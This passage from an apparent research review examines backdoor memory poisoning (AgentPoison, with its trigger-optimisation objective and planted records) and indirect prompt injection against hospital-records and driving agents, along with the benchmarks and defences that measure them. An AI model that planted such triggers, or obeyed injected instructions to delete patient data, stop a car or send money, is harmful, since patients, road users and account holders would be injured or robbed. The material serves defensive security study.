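Accidental faults sometimes harmed the paths more than the attack did. Missing words raised RoboDriveVLM's path error from 0.39 to 1.35 metres without producing any invalid outputs. Models that take no text avoid such faults but can be vulnerable to others. Motion blur raised the collision rate from 0.13% to 1.18% for UniAD, which plans without a language model, but only from 0.14% to 0.16% for RoboDriveVLM.

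### Access and closeness to a moving car

The attacks that need the least access have also come closest to a physical vehicle, as the main studies show.

| Study | What the attacker must reach | What counts as success | Closest test to a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Training data, then the street and the language of the question | Chosen text in an answer | Edited still images |
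| Burbano and colleagues | A place in the camera's view, and the same model for practice | A chosen command | Printed signs photographed by a small robot car |
| Ling and colleagues | A place in the camera's view | A chosen word in a reply | Printed signs and a camera-equipped ground vehicle |
| Liao and colleagues | Software or a voice channel that feeds the prompt | No usable path | Recorded drives |

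None of these tests put an attacked model in control of a full-sized car. Ling and colleagues note that vision-language models are still too slow for most safety-critical control and mainly serve as aids that describe or interpret a scene. That may be changing, as *DrivingBench* (September 2026) has such models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a course of small cones in a car park, though without an attacker. Researchers could test malicious signs on a similar closed course without endangering anyone.

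### What a collision check could stop

A car doesn't have to carry out whatever its language model decides. Ordinary software can sit between the model and the controls, like the collision check in Agent-Driver. A simpler version measures the gap ahead with radar or lidar and brakes if the gap is shorter than the stopping distance:

d = v t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs 23 metres to stop. The rule doesn't depend on written text, so a sign can't change its result.

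Such a check would probably have blocked the most dangerous commands in *CHAI*, since the pedestrians or the other robot were directly ahead. Burbano and colleagues scored the command itself, so their published rates can't confirm this. Wang and colleagues and Ling and colleagues scored text, and Liao and colleagues scored paths as the model wrote them. None of these scores reflects a rule-based check that could override the model. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* left a safety check on, but it approved every altered speed.

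A collision check would also miss attacks that divert a car without causing a collision. *Beyond Crash* aims for normal-looking driving on the way to the attacker's destination, which would not trigger the check. To catch this, the car would need to compare its path with the planned route. A collision check also needs its own sensor data. If it relies on the predictions of a world model with a backdoor, it will miss the same pedestrian as the planner.

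When the model returns no path, as in the RoboDriveVLM tests, the car needs a fallback rule. It could follow its last valid three-second path until it gets a new one. With frames half a second apart, that path would run out after six failures in a row. If each frame had an independent 51% chance of failing, this would happen in about 2% of six-frame stretches (0.51⁶ ≈ 0.02). But an injection that stays in the prompt could make every frame fail. The car would then have to slow down and stop, and an attacker who can force it to stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

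## One memory attack on both a records agent and a driving agent

Researchers usually attack either a records agent or a driving agent, so differences in success rates could come from the attack, the model or how each team counted successes. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) removed much of that uncertainty by running one attack, AgentPoison, on both EHRAgent and Agent-Driver. AgentPoison adds a few harmful entries to the agent's memory, which the agent retrieves when a request contains a short phrase called a backdoor trigger. Requests without the phrase should retrieve ordinary entries, so the agent appears to work normally. Chen and colleagues also attacked a general question-answering agent, which matters here only because the published averages include its results.

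### What the attacker needs

The attacker must be able to add records to the memory, must know which retrieval model turns requests into vectors, and must get the trigger into a later request, whereas an attacker using MINJA only asks questions.

Chen and colleagues justify the write access by pointing to memories hosted by an outside company and to sources anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia fits the question-answering agent better than the other two, because the public can't edit a hospital's store of past queries or a carmaker's collection of recorded drives. To alter those, the attacker would have to be an insider or a supplier, or break in. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes another way to write to an agent's memory, through tools whose corrupted output the agent saves during normal work, but the AgentPoison tests didn't use it.

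Knowing the exact retrieval model matters less, because triggers that Chen and colleagues found with one model generally worked on others too, especially those trained in a similar way. An attacker could therefore find triggers with a free model and then use them against an agent that has a private one.

However, neither test used the agent's published retrieval method. Chen and colleagues instead gave both agents retrieval models that turn text into vectors. The published EHRAgent compares spelling. The published Agent-Driver first selects past drives by comparing only the car's motion, goal and recent path, so a phrase would have no effect on that selection.

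### A separate region for triggered requests

Retrieval models place similar texts close together. The attacker looks for a phrase that moves any request containing it to a region with no ordinary requests. The planted records contain the same phrase, so they lie in that region too and become the nearest neighbours of every request that contains it.

Let q ⊕ x be request q with trigger x inserted, and E the function that turns text into a vector. The attacker takes a sample Q of requests and sorts the ordinary stored requests into N groups with centres cₙ. The uniqueness loss is the average distance between triggered requests and those centres, with a minus sign so that a lower value is better for the attacker:

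L_uni(x) = −(1 / (N|Q|)) Σₙ Σ_q ‖E(q ⊕ x) − cₙ‖

The compactness loss is the average distance between the triggered requests and their own mean, Ē(x):

L_cpt(x) = (1 / |Q|) Σ_q ‖E(q ⊕ x) − Ē(x)‖

The attacker searches for the phrase that minimises

L_uni(x) + λ L_cpt(x), subject to L_tar(x) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(x) ≤ η_coh

λ sets the weight given to compactness. L_tar is minus the average probability that the model takes the attacker's target action, so the first limit is meant to ensure that the trigger works. L_coh measures how improbable each token of the triggered request is under GPT-2, a small language model, so the second limit keeps the phrase readable. Chen and colleagues list η_tar as 0.8. L_tar is never positive, so that limit would exclude nothing as written, and they presumably mean a probability of at least 0.8.

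A two-dimensional example shows why the attacker needs both losses. Suppose all ordinary requests lie near (0, 0) and Euclidean distance measures similarity. A first trigger moves two requests to (3, 4) and (3, −4). Each is 5 from the ordinary requests and 4 from the pair's midpoint, so with λ = 1 the objective is −5 + 4 = −1. If the attacker plants a record at (3, 4) and a clinician's request lands at (3, −4), the planted record is 8 away and the ordinary ones are 5 away, so the agent retrieves ordinary records and the attack fails.

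A better trigger moves the same requests to (8, 1) and (8, −1). They are about 8.1 from the ordinary requests and 1 from their own midpoint, which gives an objective of about −7.1. The clinician's request is 2 from the planted record, so the agent retrieves that record. Without the trigger, the request stays near (0, 0), far from the planted record.

Removing either loss also made the attack less effective in the real tests, which used GPT-3.5. Without the uniqueness loss, the share of requests that retrieved only planted records fell from 98.9% to 65.6% for EHRAgent and from 80.0% to 57.4% for Agent-Driver. Without the compactness loss, it fell to 82.0% for EHRAgent and 63.0% for Agent-Driver.

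The planted records differed between the two agents. For EHRAgent, Chen and colleagues replaced the solution in a genuine example with a harmful one. For Agent-Driver, they added only the trigger to real situations in which the recorded action was already to stop. The model can then learn to associate the trigger with stopping, even though every planted solution is correct. A manufacturer that checked each record against the human driver's action would find nothing wrong.

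### Three success rates and two kinds of harm

Chen and colleagues measure retrieval, action and final effect separately. ASR-r is the share of test requests for which every retrieved record is planted. ASR-a is the share of those requests in which the model chooses the target action. ASR-t is the share of all test requests that end in the final effect.

The strict definition of ASR-r suits Agent-Driver because its language model picks one of the retrieved experiences and could pick a genuine one. Because Chen and colleagues planted only two records in EHRAgent, the definition also implies that the version they tested retrieved at most two per request, whereas the published agent retrieves four.

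In the records test, the target action is a statement in the model's reasoning that it will delete a patient's data. The final effect is a deletion command in the agent's code, so counting these effects doesn't establish that any data was deleted.

In the driving test, the target action is a sudden stop. The final effect occurs if the planned path ζ̂ departs too far from the human driver's path ζ over the next T = 3 seconds:

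(1/T) ∫ ‖ζ̂(s) − ζ(s)‖² ds > τ

where τ is a preset threshold. A swerve can exceed the threshold as well as a stop, and the car doesn't have to hit anything.

### Where the attack loses force

The main comparison uses GPT-3.5 and a contrastive retrieval model, which is trained to place matching texts close together and other texts far apart. Multiplying ASR-r by ASR-a gives the share of all requests that passed both of the first two steps.

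| | EHRAgent | Agent-Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests | 100 | 250 |
| Records in memory | about 700 | about 23,000 |
| Planted records | 2 | 20 |
| Length of trigger | 2 tokens | 6 tokens |
| ASR-r, only planted records retrieved | 98.9% | 80.0% |
| ASR-a, target action after retrieval | 97.9% | 68.5% |
| ASR-r × ASR-a | 96.8% | 54.8% |
| ASR-t, final effect | 58.3% | 56.8% |

The two final rates differ by 1.5 points, which is well within the sampling error of tests this small, but the attack reaches them in different ways. With EHRAgent, the attack almost always succeeds at retrieval and planning, but its success rate drops by about 38 points between the plan and the code. The agent has to turn the plan into a program, which gives it another chance to depart from the plan. Chen and colleagues mention built-in safety filters, but they don't show how much of the drop these explain.

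On Agent-Driver, most of the attack's failures happen earlier. A fifth of the requests retrieve at least one ordinary record, and nearly a third of the others don't lead to a stop. Almost none fail after that. ASR-t is 2 points higher than the product of the success rates for those two steps, a difference of about five requests out of 250, so some paths must have exceeded the threshold without passing both steps.

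This suggests that a hospital could add a simple control at the last step by giving the agent a read-only database account. That would block the deletion even if the agent retrieved only planted records, although an attacker could then choose a target that only needs reading, such as another patient's data. A carmaker has no equally simple control. Agent-Driver's collision check looks for obstacles near the planned path, and a sudden stop on an open road doesn't bring the car closer to any obstacle ahead.

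The pattern is less clear in the other six combinations that Chen and colleagues tested. An end-to-end retrieval model is trained together with the model that writes the answers. The Llama-3 model is the 70-billion-parameter version for EHRAgent and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version for Agent-Driver.

| Agent | Model | Retrieval | ASR-r | ASR-a | ASR-r × ASR-a | ASR-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
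| EHRAgent | GPT-3.5 | End-to-end | 97.9% | 91.7% | 89.8% | 53.7% |
| EHRAgent | Llama-3 | Contrastive | 100.0% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 65.6% |
| EHRAgent | Llama-3 | End-to-end | 96.7% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 68.9% |
| Agent-Driver | GPT-3.5 | End-to-end | 84.4% | 64.9% | 54.8% | 59.6% |
| Agent-Driver | Llama-3 | Contrastive | 78.0% | 94.7% | 73.9% | 54.7% |
| Agent-Driver | Llama-3 | End-to-end | 82.4% | 93.2% | 76.8% | 58.9% |

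With Llama-3, EHRAgent rarely stated that it would delete data, but the attack's final effect occurred in about two thirds of cases. The model may have copied the deletion code from the planted records without first stating what it would do, in which case ASR-a misses much of the attack. Or the test may have counted other failures as attack successes, since this model answered only about a third of ordinary questions correctly.

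Agent-Driver's ASR-t stays between 54.7% and 59.6% even though its ASR-a ranges from 64.9% to 94.7%. The scenes may limit how high ASR-t can go, because a sudden stop barely changes the path if the human driver was already moving slowly or waiting at a light.

### Checking the headline figures

The abstract claims an average attack success rate above 80% on each agent. That matches the retrieval success rate (ASR-r), which averages 81.2% over all agents and models, but the final effect averages 62.6%. Even ASR-r isn't above 80% for every agent. It averages 98.4% for EHRAgent and 81.2% for Agent-Driver, but 63.8% for the question-answering agent. The final effect averages 61.6% for EHRAgent and 57.5% for Agent-Driver.

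The abstract also gives a poisoning rate below 0.1%. This is correct for Agent-Driver, where 20 of 23,000 records were poisoned (0.09%), but the rate for the records agent was higher, at two of about 700 (nearly 0.3%).

A third claim, that normal performance drops by less than 1%, holds for both agents. Accuracy without the trigger fell by at most 0.7 points for Agent-Driver and 0.1 points for EHRAgent, and in some combinations it rose. A routine accuracy test would therefore not reveal the planted records.

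A more serious gap is that Chen and colleagues give no ASR-t for the agents without an attack, so readers can't tell how many of the final effects would have occurred anyway. In Long and Li's later tests, some of Agent-Driver's paths counted as attack successes even when there was no attack. An unprompted deletion command should be much rarer than a poor path, but the Llama-3 results make a baseline necessary for the records agent too.

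The competing attacks give another reason to doubt that a high ASR-t shows AgentPoison's retrieval method caused the harm. GCG, which Long and Li also used for comparison, made EHRAgent with GPT-3.5 retrieve only planted records in 9.4% of cases, yet its ASR-t was 45.8%. BadChain, which plants false reasoning steps, had an ASR-r of 31.1% with Llama-3 and contrastive retrieval, but its ASR-t was 65.6%, the same as AgentPoison's. These attacks may have worked because the agent retrieved a single planted record alongside a genuine one, or because of the wording of the trigger itself.

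In one respect, Chen and colleagues made the test harder for the attacker: they added 700 records from successful runs to EHRAgent's memory. They did this because EHRAgent starts with only four examples, and almost every attack succeeded often against a memory that small. A hospital that has just installed such an agent would be closer to the four-example case. It could start with a larger set of checked examples, so that the agent is less likely to retrieve planted ones.

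### Rephrasing helps the records agent much more

A hospital or carmaker could have a language model rewrite each request before retrieval to try to remove the trigger. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 and also tried changing the trigger but not the planted records.

| Change | EHRAgent, ASR-r | EHRAgent, ASR-t | Agent-Driver, ASR-r | Agent-Driver, ASR-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 58.3% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
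| Three random letters added to the trigger | 90.3% | 53.8% | 46.9% | 45.0% |
| One word added to the trigger | 93.0% | 57.2% | 78.4% | 52.5% |
| Trigger rephrased | 85.1% | 50.0% | 66.0% | 49.7% |
| Whole request rephrased | 34.0% | 17.0% | 78.4% | 50.0% |

Rephrasing the whole request cut EHRAgent's ASR-t to 17.0% but left Agent-Driver's at 50.0%. Accuracy on ordinary requests didn't suffer, at 75.1% for EHRAgent and 92.0% for Agent-Driver. The main text still describes the trigger as resilient to this defence, based on the results for Agent-Driver and the question-answering agent. The EHRAgent result appears only in the appendix.

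Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the wording of the triggers may be responsible. EHRAgent's trigger is two tokens long and unrelated to medicine, so a model asked to restate a clinical question could easily drop it. Agent-Driver's reads like driving advice, which a model would tend to keep. The results for EHRAgent fit this explanation, because rephrasing the trigger alone while preserving its meaning weakened the attack far less than rephrasing the whole question. An attacker who knew about the defence could choose a more medical phrase for EHRAgent, so 17.0% may understate the remaining risk.

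A perplexity filter is another common defence. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens. The filter rejects requests above a set value. It lowered Agent-Driver's ASR-t only from 56.8% to 47.2%, though it cut GCG's from 37.8% to 4.6%. The weak effect on AgentPoison isn't surprising, because the readability limit L_coh in the attacker's objective controls almost the same quantity. GCG has no such limit and produces strings that look like nonsense.

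### Getting the phrase into a request

All these success rates assume that the trigger is already in the request. When Gowda (2026) reproduced AgentPoison in *MEMSAD*, retrieval returned at least one planted record for 25% of requests without the trigger and 100% with it. This is an easier standard than ASR-r, so these figures can't be compared directly with the original ones. Gowda notes that an attacker needs access to the channel that carries requests to insert the trigger, for example through control of the front-end software or a prompt injection.

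A clinician types questions to EHRAgent, so the phrase could arrive in text that the clinician copies from a letter. An attacker with a staff account could also type it directly, without having to trick a colleague. Deleting a patient's data harms the patient whoever makes the request.

The car's software writes Agent-Driver's requests from sensor readings, the car's motion and its goal, so a bystander can't add a phrase to them. An attacker would have to alter the software that composes the request or a source it copies from, such as a map service that supplies free text. A passenger might be able to add a phrase if the software copied spoken destinations word for word. Text on a sign would work only if the perception software transcribed it into the request, which the functions in the published Agent-Driver don't do.

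An attacker who controls the software that writes the request hardly needs AgentPoison, because they could use the same access to send false sensor readings or tell the car directly to stop. The memory attack would still have the advantage of staying inactive during tests, but the attacker would have to compromise two parts of the car.

Machine-written requests should also be easier to protect than a clinician's questions, because they follow a fixed format and an ordinary program could reject anything that isn't an expected label or number. Such a check would suit a car far better than having a language model rephrase a list of coordinates, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one.

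### Reruns on newer models

In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (October 2026), Liu, Liang and colleagues reran AgentPoison on EHRAgent with two newer models and four planted records. They used two retrieval models, DPR (contrastive) and REALM (end-to-end). Without a defence, ASR-r was 100% in every combination, but the final effect varied widely.

| Model | Questions | ASR-t with DPR | ASR-t with REALM |
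|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | eICU | 100% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | MIMIC-III | 100% | 23.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | eICU | 62.5% | 59.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MIMIC-III | 37.5% | 13.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini was no safer than GPT-3.5 on the eICU questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually chose the target action but resisted the attack more often at the last step. For GPT-5.4-mini on MIMIC-III, changing the retrieval model reduced ASR-t from 100% to 23.0%, although the agent retrieved only planted records both times. The attacker optimises a separate trigger phrase for each retrieval model, so the phrase's wording may explain the difference.

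The original tests also suggest that the trigger's wording affects what the agent does after retrieval. When Chen and colleagues dropped the limit on L_tar, which is meant to make the target action more likely, EHRAgent's ASR-t with GPT-3.5 rose from 58.3% to 83.6%. A single trigger per configuration is weak evidence for comparing models or domains, and repeating the search several times would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

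The reruns did not include driving, so the evidence on Agent-Driver still comes from the original tests, which used GPT-3.5 and a small Llama-3 model, and from Long and Li's comparison, which also used GPT-3.5. In that comparison, AgentPoison's success rate fell by 30 points when the distance threshold doubled, a far larger change than switching models made for Agent-Driver in the original tests.

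### Defences that compare records with one another

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, had the agent reason from each retrieved record separately and discard any record whose reasoning differed from the majority. The agent also stored the rejected reasoning as a lesson and consulted it before acting. On EHRAgent with GPT-4o-mini and DPR, this lowered ASR-r from 100% to 2.1% and ASR-t from 100% to 36.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 83.0% to 71.3%, a large drop for a records agent. As in the original tests, the attack achieved its final effect on far more requests than the number that retrieved only planted records, and Wei and colleagues don't explain why.

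A vote among retrieved records protects the agent only if most of them are genuine. AgentPoison is designed to fill every retrieved place with a planted record, which would give the attacker the majority. In a test with a small Llama-3 model, ASR-t fell from 42.1% to 4.3% as the number of retrieved records rose from two to eight, as one would expect if genuine records began to outnumber planted ones. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this weakness by flooding the memory with forged records that agree with one another. When Liu and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against four planted records, ASR-t on eICU with DPR was still 65.2% for GPT-5.4-mini, though only 11.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

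Liu and colleagues' own defence, DREAM, doesn't wait for a request. It adds a little random noise to each stored vector v, giving ṽ, and scores how well the record holds up:

R = sim(ṽ, v) + p + exp(2(sim(ṽ, v) − 1))

Here p is higher when the noisy vector stays closer to its original than to the average of the whole memory. Records with unusually low scores gradually lose weight in retrieval. With DPR, this defense reduced ASR-t for GPT-5.4-mini to 2.1% on eICU and to zero on MIMIC-III, and the rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 were almost as low. A perplexity filter and a language model that audited the retrieved records each left GPT-5.4-mini's ASR-t on eICU at 100%.

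DREAM's results are the best so far, but the reason isn't clear from the formula. The last term depends only on sim(ṽ, v), so it adds no information beyond the first term. The middle term favours records that lie far from the average, which is where AgentPoison is designed to put its records. Some of the protection may come from another part of DREAM, which preserves records that helped the agent complete earlier tasks. If so, a hospital would need a reliable way to tell which of the agent's earlier answers were right.

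Liu and colleagues also report that DREAM raises accuracy on ordinary questions, from 70.8% to 85.0% for GPT-5.4-mini on eICU. However, the undefended eICU results with DPR are all consistent with a test of 24 questions, while most of the defended ones are consistent with a test of 187. If the two runs used different questions, the gain may not be real. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how DREAM works could try to design records that survive the noise.

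Gowda proposes checking records before they enter memory and rejecting any that are unusually similar to past requests, because a planted record has to resemble the requests it targets. But AgentPoison's records mainly resemble requests that contain the trigger, so the check may have little to compare them with until someone has used the trigger. Gowda reports that combined defences caught every planted record with no false alarms, but that replacing words with synonyms evaded detection and left retrieval almost unchanged.

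### Memories that rewrite what they store

AgentPoison needs the memory to keep the trigger and the harmful solution together, exactly as the attacker wrote them. Many newer memory systems instead use a language model to extract what seems important and save it in new words.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, adapted AgentPoison so that the attacker had to plant the record through conversation, and tested it on a medical question-answering agent with 2,000 ordinary records. The attack succeeded on 51% of triggered questions when the memory stored text word for word, on 8% with the A-Mem system, and on none with LangMem or Mem0. The language model sometimes dropped the trigger as irrelevant, saved it separately from the harmful content, or reworded it.

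This protection was specific to AgentPoison's kind of trigger. Wang and colleagues designed a trigger that resembles a name and is part of the same statement as the harmful content, so the memory system tends to keep both. With the same three memory systems, the attack succeeded on 77% to 94% of triggered questions to the medical agent. On a personal assistant with Mem0, it succeeded at least 82% of the time with each of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

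Rewriting also protects only the records that pass through it. The attacker in the original AgentPoison tests writes directly to the store and would bypass the extraction step, so a hospital or carmaker that adopts such a memory still has to control who can edit the underlying database.

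## What general agent-security benchmarks measure and what they miss

Researchers tested EHRAgent, Agent-Driver and other driving models with attacks designed for each case. A hospital or carmaker choosing a model could more easily use general security benchmarks, which already provide attack success rates for many models. Most of these rates come from agents that handle email, bank payments and hotel bookings. How well they apply to patient records or cars depends on what the tasks contain, where the attack enters and what counts as success.

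### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank, all filled with invented data. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker hides an instruction in text the agent has to read, telling it to send money to the attacker's account. Every attack in the benchmark is an indirect prompt injection like this one.

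AgentDojo pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. Its banking setting has 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, which makes 144 cases, and its four settings together have 629. The benchmark now offers more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts. If the money has gone to the attacker, the attack counts as successful, whatever the agent wrote in its reply. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent could hijack the judge too. They report the attack success rate and two task scores, one with attacks and one without.

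In 2024, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases when the injected message addressed both the model and the user by name. The most effective defence, a tool filter, lowered this to 7.5%. The filter makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, so an agent that only has to summarise emails has no tool for sending them. It can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the cases. EHRAgent would have this problem with every question, because it answers by writing code, and code that can read a record may also be able to delete one.

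Newer models resist the original attack better. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports no successful attacks on two current models, one of them Gemini 3 Flash, in 20 banking cases each. With so few cases, an attack that truly succeeds 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never succeeding against a given model. Gemini also completed only 60% of its tasks under attack, compared with all of them without it, and the attack success rate doesn't measure that drop.

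The same tests included a gateway outside the model that blocked payments to anyone not on an approved list. It kept the attack success rate at zero, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and both models' task scores without attacks fell from 100% to 80%. A hospital that restricted referrals to a fixed list of clinics could similarly block legitimate referrals to new ones.

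AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, covers shopping, daily life and GitHub. Some of its third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent can't do well by ignoring all outside text. Similarly, a driving model can't do well by ignoring all road signs.

### The same attack in a different place

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran AgentDojo's tasks on 13 models and gave each agent a tool controlled by the attacker. They varied only the position of the attack text, placing it either in the tool's reply or in its description. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the reply and in 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% for the reply and 6.8% for the description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was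 more vulnerable depended on where the text was placed.

Testing only the replies would have understated the higher of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points across models, but by 65.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 29.4 for GPT-5.4. A carmaker that chose Gemini 3 Flash for its low rate on replies would have picked a model very vulnerable to harmful tool descriptions, which FuncPoison uses to attack Agent-Driver.

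A model's weak point carries over to some extent from one field to another. Sakib, Haque and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's settings to predict which position would be riskier for each model in the fourth, and their predictions were right 76.9% of the time. But all four settings involve office or consumer tasks, so this is only modest evidence that the same holds in hospitals.

An average over many scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes contests in which one model attacks another. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.9% of its 315 contests as defender, but it lost 9 of 15 when it had to protect a secret, and 30 of 60 in a repeat. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3 of 60 in that repeat, but it was weaker against false claims of authority, which succeeded in 26 of 60 contests against Gemini and none of 60 against Claude. A hospital's choice of model might therefore depend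 on whether it worries more about leaks or forged referral letters.

### InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and RAS-Eval

InjecAgent (Zhan and colleagues, 2024) has 1,054 cases and distinguishes attacks that cause direct harm from those that steal data. Baek and colleagues list 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, and 17 × 62 = 1,054, which suggests that the benchmark tests every pairing. Debenedetti and colleagues note that InjecAgent gives the model a single tampered tool reply and doesn't test whether the agent's own planning would have led to that reply. MPIB has the same limitation for its poisoned medical documents.

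Agent Security Bench, published in 2025 by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, covers more kinds of attack, including prompt injection, memory poisoning and backdoors in the agent's planning. It has ten agents in ten scenarios, with 50 ordinary tasks and 400 attack tasks, and measures attack success and the agents' usefulness. Its scenarios include medicine and autonomous driving, so it is the closest of these benchmarks to the domain tests. However, its tools are simulated, so its medical agent doesn't query a hospital database and its driving agent doesn't plan from recorded camera images.

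Fu, Yuan and Wang (2025) argue in *RAS-Eval* that simulated tools hide weaknesses such as poor login checks and insecure data transfer. Their benchmark can run real tools, some of which need internet access and login tokens. They cite healthcare as a reason for building it, but none of its seven scenarios involves medicine or driving. The scenarios are academic work, scheduling, web search, operating systems, databases, finance and general tasks.

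RAS-Eval has 80 tasks but 3,802 attacks, because Fu and colleagues wrote two kinds of attack for each tool and combined them. A task that uses n tools can produce up to

2²ⁿ − 1

attacks, which is 3 for one tool and 255 for four. A few long tasks can therefore supply a large share of the cases, and the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests.

Fu and colleagues ran these attacks only on GLM4-Flash, a small Chinese model, and report an average success rate of 73.4%. They count an attack as successful if the agent calls the targeted tool and the tool's output contains what the attacker wanted. But some of the attacks replace the tool's output, so they can count as successful as soon as the agent calls the tool, even if the agent then recognises the output as false. The share of tasks completed is easier to interpret, and it fell under attack from 61.4% to 38.8% on average. In finance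 it rose from 50.0% to 61.6%, probably because the attacked set contains some tasks many more times than others.

### MemoryDojo and attacks that outlast a session

All of AgentDojo's cases end with the session in which the agent reads the malicious text. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) links AgentDojo's tasks into 155 longer sequences to test what happens afterwards. Each task runs in a new session, but the agent keeps its long-term memory. The attacker only adds text to one tool reply, usually in the first session. For example, the text might claim that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address.

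Yang and colleagues use two main measures of later harm:

task-level reach = (later tasks on which the agent does what the attacker wants) / (all later tasks)

behavioral reach = (sequences with at least one such task) / (all sequences)

The experiments tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. They also used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rewrite the malicious text for each memory system over several rounds. The table's last column comes from longer sequences that mix all four settings and begin with about 50 sessions of ordinary chat already in memory.

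| Memory system | Success in the first session, rewritten text | Later tasks affected, rewritten text | Sequences affected, original text | Sequences affected, rewritten text | Sequences affected, after chat history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 44.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 9.3% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 21.0% | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
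| Memora | 24.7% | 29.8% | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

With the rewritten text, the attack succeeded more often on later tasks than in the session that introduced it, for all five systems. Testing only the first session would have made the A-MEM agent look fairly resistant, with a 19.4% attack success rate, even though the attacker influenced 44.0% of its later tasks. The attack using the original text was more successful in the first session than on later tasks for every system.

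After the chat history, Memora's agent did what the attacker wanted on only 5.3% of later tasks, but each sequence had about 21 such tasks, so 45.2% of sequences had at least one failure. A hospital would probably care more about the per-sequence rate if a single wrong order could injure someone.

### Where the domain tests go further

AgentDojo scores every completed attack goal equally, so sending a harmless email counts as much as revealing a security code. Scoring by clinical severity can lead to a very different judgement of a model. On MPIB, the judge rated 40.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to questions with poisoned documents as at least misleading, but none as seriously harmful. A general benchmark could use such a scale only if it added cases that clinicians can grade.

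AgentDojo and RAS-Eval also don't test whether agents enforce access rules that vary by user, because AgentDojo's agent acts for a single user and RAS-Eval's test cases don't record who is asking. EICU-AC varies permissions by role, and it showed that one defence, putting the access rules in the agent's prompt, would have been useless on a ward. With the rules in its prompt, EHRAgent with GPT-4 correctly answered only 3.2% of permitted questions.

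EICU-AC always states the user's role truthfully. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a consumer benchmark, is harder in this respect because it includes travel customers who falsely claim rights over someone else's account. Some agents helped these customers pay from the account based on the claim alone.

General benchmarks also reveal little about memories full of nearly identical records. In MemoryDojo, chat history competes with the poisoned record for retrieval, but everyday conversation is quite unlike a banking task. Clinical questions may differ only in a patient's number, so an agent can retrieve harmless records instead of the poisoned one. With 100 harmless records in memory, the success of MINJA's patient swaps on MIMIC-III fell to 31.1%. MemoryDojo also found that a fuller memory weakens the attack, but a hospital would need to test with its own kind of records to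 learn by how much.

Those patient swaps succeeded 57.0% of the time in the main test, and the attacker needed only an ordinary account on an agent with shared memory. MPBench, the benchmark in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, excludes both memory shared between users and attackers who act as users. MemoryDojo's attacker can't change what users ask. These limits are reasonable for consumer assistants with separate memories, but a hospital agent that pooled clinicians' questions could pass both benchmarks and still be vulnerable to MINJA.

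General benchmarks rarely cover physical harm. Baek and colleagues reviewed 11 and describe only one, SafeAgentBench, as covering agents that act in a physical setting, and that setting is simulated. Driving tests measure changed paths and crashes separately. FuncPoison succeeded on 86.3% of Agent-Driver's paths by its 3-metre standard, but the collision rate under attack was 4.58%. Those collisions were with recorded objects, so neither kind of benchmark has measured what an attacked car would do on a road.

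### How much of the weakness is general

There is strong evidence that agents fail the same way in every field, which could make these differences secondary. When Dong and colleagues tried MINJA outside medicine, it succeeded 98.9% of the time on a shopping agent with GPT-4o and 68.9% of the time on an agent that answers quiz questions. Both rates are higher than the one for patient swaps. AgentPoison's published averages imply that it achieved its final effect on about 69% of requests to a general question-answering agent, again more than for EHRAgent or Agent-Driver.

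Agents therefore don't seem unusually easy to attack when they work with hospital records or driving scenes. Some of the domain tests' findings apply to agents in any field. For example, a hospital doesn't need another test on patient records to establish that an agent can copy a poisoned example.

The objection is weaker for defences. A detection instruction that worked well against MINJA on hospital records failed completely on the shopping agent, and rephrasing requests weakened AgentPoison far more on EHRAgent than on Agent-Driver. A developer who had tested either defence in only one field would have misjudged it in the other. The domain tests also provided details that are lost in an overall rate, such as how much the patient swap depends on questions about other patients, and descriptions of the consequences that a clinician or safety engineer can use.

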